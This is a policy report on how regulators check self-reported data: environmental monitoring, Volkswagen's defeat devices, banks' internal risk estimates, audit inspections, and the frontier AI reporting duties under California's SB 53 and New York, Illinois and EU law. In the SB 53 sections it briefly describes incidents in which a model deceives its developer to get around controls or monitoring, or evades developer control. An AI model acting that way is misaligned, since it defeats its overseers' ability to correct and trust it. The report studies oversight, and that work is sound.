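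Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments skip air monitoring when they expect high pollution. They compared the timing of monitor shutdowns with the governments' air quality alerts. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. To deter such shutdowns, they suggest estimating the missing values or using satellites.

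### Comparing reports with outside measurements

The Toxics Release Inventory is a US disclosure scheme under which factories report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. It covered 581 chemicals when GAO, Congress's audit office, published *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. The scheme sets no limit on releases, and many of the figures are estimates rather than measurements.

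A factory may estimate how much of a chemical it releases by subtracting the amount in its products from the amount it bought, as the National Academies describe. The estimate can be badly wrong even if the factory is honest. If a factory buys 1,000 tonnes and ships 990 in its products, it reports a release of 10 tonnes. A 1 percent error in the amount bought is also 10 tonnes, which could double the reported release or reduce it to zero.

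EPA looks for suspicious reports. Its *TRI Data Quality* lists some warning signs, such as a large change in releases, the same quantities for more than two years running, or figures that differ from what the factory told another EPA programme. These checks can find inconsistent reports, but most would miss false figures that a factory reports consistently.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match similar drops at the monitors. This suggests that some reports were inaccurate but doesn't prove it, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from factories that don't have to report.

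De Marchi and Hamilton's other test used Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The expected share of numbers starting with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. Invented numbers often spread more evenly across the digits. They reasoned that if the first digits of monitor readings for a chemical follow a declining pattern, those in factories' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Rounding and crude estimates can also disturb the pattern, so the test can identify doubtful data but can't show whether anyone lied.

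Water pollution reports did better when tested, though the test was weaker. Shimshack and Ward studied monthly reports from 217 large US pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. If mills under-reported when no inspector was present, their reported violations should have risen in months with an inspection. They found only a small and statistically insignificant relationship. But a mill that under-reported could have avoided such a rise by cutting its pollution during inspections, and managers knew about inspections in advance. Shimshack and Ward acknowledge that only secret, random checks of the water would settle the question.

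Under the Clean Air Act, EPA judges whether counties meet limits on fine particles in the air, and many of the official monitors run only every sixth day. A monitor costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. EPA publishes the monitoring calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on all six days of the cycle.

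Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard, and it was almost zero in counties with clean air. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day or near monitors for pollutants without a legal limit, and the gap closed after a monitor that ran every six days was retired. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of these patterns.

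The official readings in Zou's study could be accurate, because the air really was cleaner on monitored days. Local governments may have helped bring this about, since they were about 10 percent more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when monitors were running. For monitors that ran every third day, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3 percent and statistically insignificant, so doubling the frequency from every sixth day may remove much of the problem. Zou cautions that some sites on the every-third-day schedule still showed a response.

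### What happens after a disclosure or a fine

Firms that voluntarily report their violations might be unusually honest or just trying to look honest. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied firms that disclosed violations under EPA's leniency policy. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms, which later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The lighter treatment therefore seemed justified on average.

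An earlier version of the study, which Toffel and Short circulated in 2008, found this improvement only at facilities with clean records. These had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution after they committed to police themselves, but the study found no such evidence for facilities with worse histories. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every discloser would therefore make mistakes at the facilities with worse histories, where mistakes matter most. It is also possible that disclosure didn't cause the improvement, since firms that already planned to clean up may have been more willing to disclose.

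Reporting and record-keeping failures made up more than 90 percent of the violations that firms disclosed from 1994 to 1999, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*. Firms' willingness to disclose late paperwork does not show that they would disclose a large spill.

Fines have a clearer effect, mostly on firms that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine reduced violations across a state's paper mills by about 64 percent over the following year and by about 27 percent the year after. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours.

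The effect is large partly because violations were rare to begin with. In an average month, slightly over 2 percent of mills were in violation, so a 64 percent reduction would bring that below 1 percent. Making a fine 10 percent larger reduced the chance of a violation by only about 1 percent. Formal warnings and orders had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did. But mills were already inspected about once a year, so these results don't show that self-reports would stay honest without inspections.

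All of this relies on the mills' own reports, and a fine could lead a mill to lie instead of complying. To check for this, the study compared compliance after fines when an inspector was present and when one was not, and found no significant difference.

### Volkswagen's laboratory results

The US limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, was 0.07 grams per mile for Volkswagen's diesel cars. Volkswagen ran the official test itself and submitted the results to EPA, which retested some models. In the laboratory, the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds and stops.

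Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test and ran the emissions controls fully in the laboratory but much less on the road. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese put the actual emissions at up to 40 times the level people had assumed from the legal limits. At 40 times the limit, a car would emit 2.8 grams per mile. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but the test couldn't detect one that weakened the controls only outside the laboratory.

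The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the problem while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars sold under strict US limits were clean on real roads. It paid West Virginia University about $50,000 to test cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust as they drove. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

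The researchers published their results in 2014, and California's regulator and EPA began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California found that the updated cars still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after EPA made clear it would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, but the risk of a penalty that large evidently hadn't deterred the company, because it didn't expect to be caught.

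Regulators had seen this before with heavy truck engines. Coglianese recounts that in the 1990s, manufacturers passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. EPA alleged that on the road, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix in a way that improved responsiveness but increased emissions. The manufacturers disputed that these were defeat devices, and they settled the case. Regulators later introduced road testing for trucks but still approved passenger cars based on laboratory tests.

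After the Volkswagen case, EPA told automakers it would also test cars under other conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter, without announcing them in advance. From 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on real roads with portable equipment. It initially let these cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements are less precise. Both changes made the official test harder to recognise. Zou's six-day calendar had the same weakness as the old laboratory test because people could tell when the measurement counted.

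### Conditions for a usable report

Self-reports have been most useful in the few systems where the regulator asked for a physical quantity, specified an instrument to measure it, had another source of data to compare it with, and could impose a penalty that firms took seriously.

| Case | Physical quantity | Standard instrument | Second source of data | Credible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemours permit | Micrograms per litre | Water samples, apparently monthly at one outlet | Drinking water intake downstream | Large, but years late |
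| Acid Rain Program | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Continuous monitor with routine tests | Separate test of the same chimney | Automatic, per ton |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Weight released per year | Often none | Air monitors in some places | For failing to report, not for polluting |
| Volkswagen before 2014 | Grams per mile | Laboratory test | None on the road | Large, but detection seemed unlikely |

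The Volkswagen case suggests that the second source of data is the hardest of these to do without. Nitrogen oxides are easy to define, the laboratory equipment worked and the eventual penalty ran to billions of dollars, but for years nobody with the power to act compared the reported figure with the cars' emissions on the road. The comparison was cheap to make, because anyone could buy or rent the car and drive it.

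## How banks and listed companies report their own risk

Outsiders can't measure the chance that a bank's borrowers will stop paying the way they can measure a car's exhaust. Large banks estimate that chance themselves, and under rules that many countries adopted from 2007, the estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors and other lenders do. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because that raises their return in good years and governments bear part of the cost if the bank fails. Banks therefore have a financial incentive to report lower risk.

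Listed companies, whose shares the public can buy, have a similar reason to exaggerate their profits. But their accounts mostly describe past events, which an outside auditor can check.

### How a default estimate becomes required capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for national regulators to adopt, first tied capital to risk in 1988. It sorted assets into broad groups, each with a fixed weight. An ordinary corporate loan counted at 100 percent of its value, however safe the borrower was. The committee's second set of rules, Basel II, let banks choose between fixed weights and the internal ratings-based approach. Under the ratings-based approach, a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year, and a formula set by the regulator turns the estimate into required capital.

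The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula for the capital required per euro lent, which can be written as:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The regulator sets R, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term with N converts an average default rate into the rate for a year so bad that, under the model, a worse one occurs only once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the average loss, which banks should cover from interest income and provisions, and raises the result for longer loans.

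Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to similar companies for two and a half years and would lose 40 percent of any loan that defaulted. The table compares an honest probability of default (PD) of 1 percent with a reported PD of 0.5 percent.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | €5.6m | €3.9m |
| Minus the average loss | €0.4m | €0.2m |
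| Required capital, after the maturity adjustment | €6.6m | €5.0m |

Halving the reported PD cuts required capital by about a quarter. Regulators usually express the result as a risk weight, which the bank multiplies by a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent (the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2019)). *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), from Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), lists the two weights in this example as 82.06 and 61.88 percent. It also shows that halving the PD cuts capital by a larger percentage for safer borrowers, reaching a third when the initial PD is 0.1 percent.

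A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its own estimates of the probability of default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the process in Germany, where a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if back-testing showed that its predictions didn't fit the defaults that followed. This is a lot to supervise, since many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them.

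### Why supervisors accepted banks' own estimates

Under fixed weights, a loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a struggling one can require the same capital, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the struggling one because it pays more interest. Supervisors wanted capital requirements to rise with risk. They also wanted to encourage banks to manage risk better, and banks already knew their borrowers in more detail than any regulator could.

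In lending, the usual argument for performance standards is that capital rules based on banks' own risk estimates are better than fixed weights. Behn and colleagues accept that this would be true if regulators had full information and could enforce the rules perfectly. They doubt it in practice, because the bank that supplies the estimate benefits when it is low.

### What banks reported when capital depended on it

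Behn and colleagues could test this because German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) and others that still had fixed risk weights, and it reported PDs for both. The study covers loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models, and those 45 held about half of the loans.

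The main test uses companies that borrowed from two of these banks, where the probability of default (PD) affected required capital at one bank but not yet at the other. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of defaulting within a year. PDs were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital, which reduced required capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

In every year, companies with model-based loans defaulted more often than the banks had estimated, while the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too high. The financial crisis is a poor explanation, since a surprise recession should have made both sets of estimates too low. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the model-based loans, an increase of 76 percent.

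The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests they had some idea of the risk. The underestimates were larger at banks short of capital and where the bank estimated more of the formula's inputs itself.

Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and none of this requires it. Banks did not lower a borrower's PD when its loan moved to the new system. The bias was worst in loans made after the reform. By 2010, PDs understated actual default rates by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the first year of the new rules than for loans made the year before. A plausible explanation is that banks made more of the loans whose risk their models underestimated. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who mainly checked the ranking of borrowers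 could have missed that the PDs were too low overall.

Several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and since 2009 the biggest banks have had to give US regulators their own risk estimates for these loans. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) with the median among the banks that shared the loan, using data on 15 banks and 14,870 syndicated loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. The gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as 1 percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

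The relationship remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which they did in case some banks are simply more optimistic and hold less capital for that reason. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that these banks priced loans using information they had left out of their reports. One weakness is that some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital, so any benefit from low estimates would have come later.

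Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. In a Federal Reserve study of nine banks, Firestone and Rezende found large differences in the estimated probability of default for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, a later paper by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues that uses confidential data, attributes the differences partly to credit models and partly to banks' incentives and private information. A regulator that saw only a single low estimate could not tell which of these was responsible.

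### Trading risk, which supervisors can check daily

Banks also report the risk in the securities they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors can back-test VaR much faster than a probability of default, by counting the days when losses exceeded the reported figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 of these "exceptions" per quarter.

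In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected the reported VaR and exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter before 2007, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The overall average of 0.54 looks fine only because it combines the crisis years with the calmer ones.

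Volatile markets surprised everyone and caused part of the rise, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. A bank that takes more risk when it is short of capital should report a higher VaR, not have more exceptions, so risk-taking alone can't explain this. The effect was stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

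The penalty for a bad VaR model was mild. A bank's required capital for trading was its ten-day VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 if the bank had up to four exceptions in a year, and it rose in steps to 4 for ten or more. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. If it reports that figure, it must hold $300 million of capital, but if it reports $75 million, it must hold only $225 million. If market movements follow a normal distribution, that understatement should produce about ten exceptions a year. The multiplier then rises to 4, and the bank must hold $300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly.

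So the bank loses its saving once the exceptions accumulate, but it keeps what it saved until then. Supervisors can add to the penalty by scrutinising the bank more closely, but the expected penalty is still too small to meet Kaplow and Shavell's condition for truthful reporting. Begley and colleagues add that their model leaves out timing. A bank in trouble may be willing to accept a higher capital requirement next year, when capital may be easier to raise, in exchange for a lower one today.

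They also compared banks on either side of the limit of four exceptions, above which scrutiny increases. Banks just over the limit had already incurred much of the extra cost, and they had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. Exceptions tend to cluster in turbulent markets, but the main result held after the researchers controlled for earlier exceptions. The sample has only 16 banks, though it includes some of the largest in the world.

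### Floors, limits and stress tests

Regulators have responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. The Basel Committee's main tool is the output floor, agreed in 2017. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with standard weights, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5 percent of the standard one.

If the loans in the earlier example were the bank's whole business and had a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor would require at least €5.8 million of capital. A bank that honestly reports a PD of 1 percent needs €6.6 million, so reporting half that PD would save it about €0.8 million instead of €1.6 million. But once the floor applies, a bank that makes its loans safer gets no further reduction in required capital, which is the flaw that internal models were supposed to fix.

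Other limits apply to the models directly. The Basel Committee doesn't allow a probability of default below 0.05 percent for any borrower except governments. It also bars banks from estimating loss given default themselves for some types of borrower, typically large companies and other banks. These borrowers default so rarely that there is little data to test an estimate against.

The European Union is phasing in the output floor, which is 55 percent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, the floor in the example would be €4.4 million, too low to stop the bank from halving its PD. Britain plans to start phasing in its floor in 2027.

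The United States is going further. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital both with standard weights and with internal models, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026, regulators proposed to replace the model-based calculation with a more detailed set of standard weights, according to *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* notes that the proposal would also standardise the requirements for trading and operational risk. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

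The proposal would toughen the response to understated risk, but it would also reduce the highest-quality capital that the largest banks must hold by up to an estimated 4.8 percent. Giving up internal models makes it harder for a bank to lower its capital requirement by changing its own estimates, but it doesn't determine how much capital is enough.

Supervisors also make their own predictions. In the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, staff describe a severe hypothetical recession and use the Fed's models to project each large bank's losses. The projected fall in a bank's capital helps determine its capital requirement. The bank supplies the data on its loans but doesn't choose the model.

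This approach shares a weakness with Volkswagen's laboratory test. Banks that know exactly how the Fed's models work can buy assets whose risk the models underestimate. Partly for this reason, the Fed kept some details confidential for years, while banks complained that they couldn't understand or challenge the results. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes in September to make its test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The changes will help banks find errors in the models, and probably also exploit them.

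### Company accounts and the inspectors of auditors

Financial regulation has a second system for checking self-reports, for the accounts of listed companies. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid its debts. The next year, the telecoms company WorldCom revealed a larger accounting fraud. At the time, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work. Congress responded to the two scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

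The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important false statements, and that they have told the auditor about any fraud by managers and any serious weakness in the company's controls. Controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second employee to approve large payments. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

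Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. The first chief executive to stand trial under this part of the Act, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The Act partly gets around this problem by requiring management to assess the company's controls each year. This makes it harder for firms to avoid investigating themselves, which Pfaff and Sanchirico worried about.

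An outside auditor then tests the accounts. The auditor might count goods in a warehouse or ask a bank to confirm the company's cash balance. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. The company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

The Act's main innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks auditors and charges fees to listed companies and brokers. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, partly at random but mostly by risk. They read the auditor's files and question the staff to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't repeat the audit.

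Auditors often fail to gather enough evidence to support their opinions on companies' accounts. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reported that inspectors found at least one serious gap in evidence in 29 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2020. The rate rose to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. The four largest audit firms did better, at 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. In audits with these gaps, the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the accounts were right, but the accounts weren't necessarily wrong. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and changes in which audits they pick make the trend hard to interpret.

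Comparing auditors who faced inspections with auditors who did not gives better evidence on whether inspections improve audits. For years, China and some other countries kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, although local firms there audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors and found that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. When China let inspectors in during 2022, they found serious gaps in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed.

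Investors also seem to have found companies' profit figures more credible once the PCAOB began inspecting the companies' auditors. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to profit announcements after the inspections began. These measures are indirect, but they are consistent with one another, and the improvement is probably real.

Inspections are also less reliable when firms know in advance which audits will be checked. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and colleagues reworked the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

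### Predictions and records

An auditor can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but nobody can directly check whether a borrower's true probability of default (PD) was 1 percent or 0.5 percent, because the borrower either defaults or doesn't. To test a bank's PD estimates, the regulator has to wait for many outcomes, and defaults are rare.

Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers, each with a true annual probability of default of 1 percent, and it reports 0.5 percent. Over five years, the regulator should see about five defaults where the bank predicted two or three. But even if defaults are independent of one another, there is a one-in-eight chance of seeing two or fewer. Defaults actually cluster, so a few years with few defaults are even weaker evidence that the bank's estimate is right. No regulator will ever have enough data to test the capital formula's assumptions about a very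 bad year that happens once in a thousand years.

Frontier developers report both facts and predictions. Someone with access could check which evaluations a developer ran, on which version of a model and with what scores, much as an auditor checks a bank balance. A developer's conclusion that a model is very unlikely to help someone kill thousands of people is a prediction. It is harder to test than a bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default, because there is no history of such disasters from which to calculate a rate, and the developer may replace the model within a year.

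The studies of banks avoided the long wait for defaults by comparing several banks' estimates of risk for the same borrowers. A bank whose estimates were always lower than the others' stood out, whether or not anyone defaulted. Developers mostly assess their own models, so a difference between two developers' estimates could just reflect a difference between their models. A comparable test would need several teams to assess the same model, including at least one that gained nothing from a low estimate.

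Even then, a comparison only shows which banks differ from the rest. If every bank underestimates a borrower's risk, the median estimate is also too low. Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. Behn and colleagues used the interest rates that banks charged as a check. These are less exposed to this problem because a bank that underprices a risky loan loses its own money.

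## What frontier AI laws require developers to report

The largest AI developers were publishing safety plans and test results before any law required it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the practice compulsory when it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed comparable duties on developers since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them.

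### California's SB 53

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 (Mission Local, 2026), then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, set out an approach called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then get the power to check the companies' claims.

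SB 53 came to rely more on trusting developers as it moved through the legislature. A version from July 2025 required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law requires none. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of their internal use of models confidential.

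The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model has a dangerous capability, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which are all a thief would need to copy a model's abilities). The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

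The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

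Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A model used only inside the company needs no public report, but the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it chooses.

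Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year.

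The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. Only one clause can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

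The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception would not protect a developer that claimed to have run a test it never ran, but it would usually protect one that gave a low estimate of a risk nobody knows how to measure. German banks' optimistic estimates of default risk might well have passed as reasonable too.

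Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Employees who work on these risks can report their company to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company from retaliating.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

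Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main remaining difference is how quickly developers must report an incident. New York will give them 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White point out, and they will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make its own rules, so New York's requirements could become more specific without another vote in the legislature.

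Large frontier developers must also identify themselves in a statement filed with the New York office. The fine for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of developers that have filed (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026)). Outsiders could therefore see if a developer was missing.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois copied most of its definitions and thresholds from the other two states. It added an annual independent audit from 2028. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open.

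The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, keep their cybersecurity adequate, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

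A signatory to the Code sends its safety framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. It has two days to file a first incident report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Code requires much less public disclosure than the state laws do, since signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to manage the risk.

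| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
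| **Usual incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Public documents** | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Summaries, where needed |
| **Maximum fine** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

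The state fines in the table come from SB 53 itself, BillTrack50 (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, which is closer to what would make failing to report expensive for a company of that size. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. No state agency has comparable powers under the three US laws.

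### Federal law has not displaced the state laws

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes President Trump's executive orders that try to limit state AI legislation, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, independent audits or tests before release. None had become law by late November, according to *United States*, Tam's summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

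A federal law could still replace the states' reporting duties. The draft Great American AI Act would set duties much like those of the three states, but it would block a much wider range of state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would block. Anthropic has circulated a bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. That bill would also override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

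SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict. The federal government has acted without a statute. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Neither step depended on information the companies had to report under state law.

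### Plans that developers write for themselves

Critics often complain that these laws only hold developers to their own plans. Sorting the duties by type shows how true this is.

| Duty | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | All three states | Management-based, plus disclosure |
| Publish a report with each new model | All three states | Disclosure |
| Send the regulator summaries of internal-use risks | All three states | Disclosure, in confidence |
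| Report critical safety incidents by a deadline | All three states; EU | Disclosure |
| Run an internal channel for staff to report safety concerns | California; Illinois | Prescriptive |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Prescriptive |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU | Management-based, close to a general duty |
| Keep cybersecurity "adequate" | EU | Performance, loosely defined |

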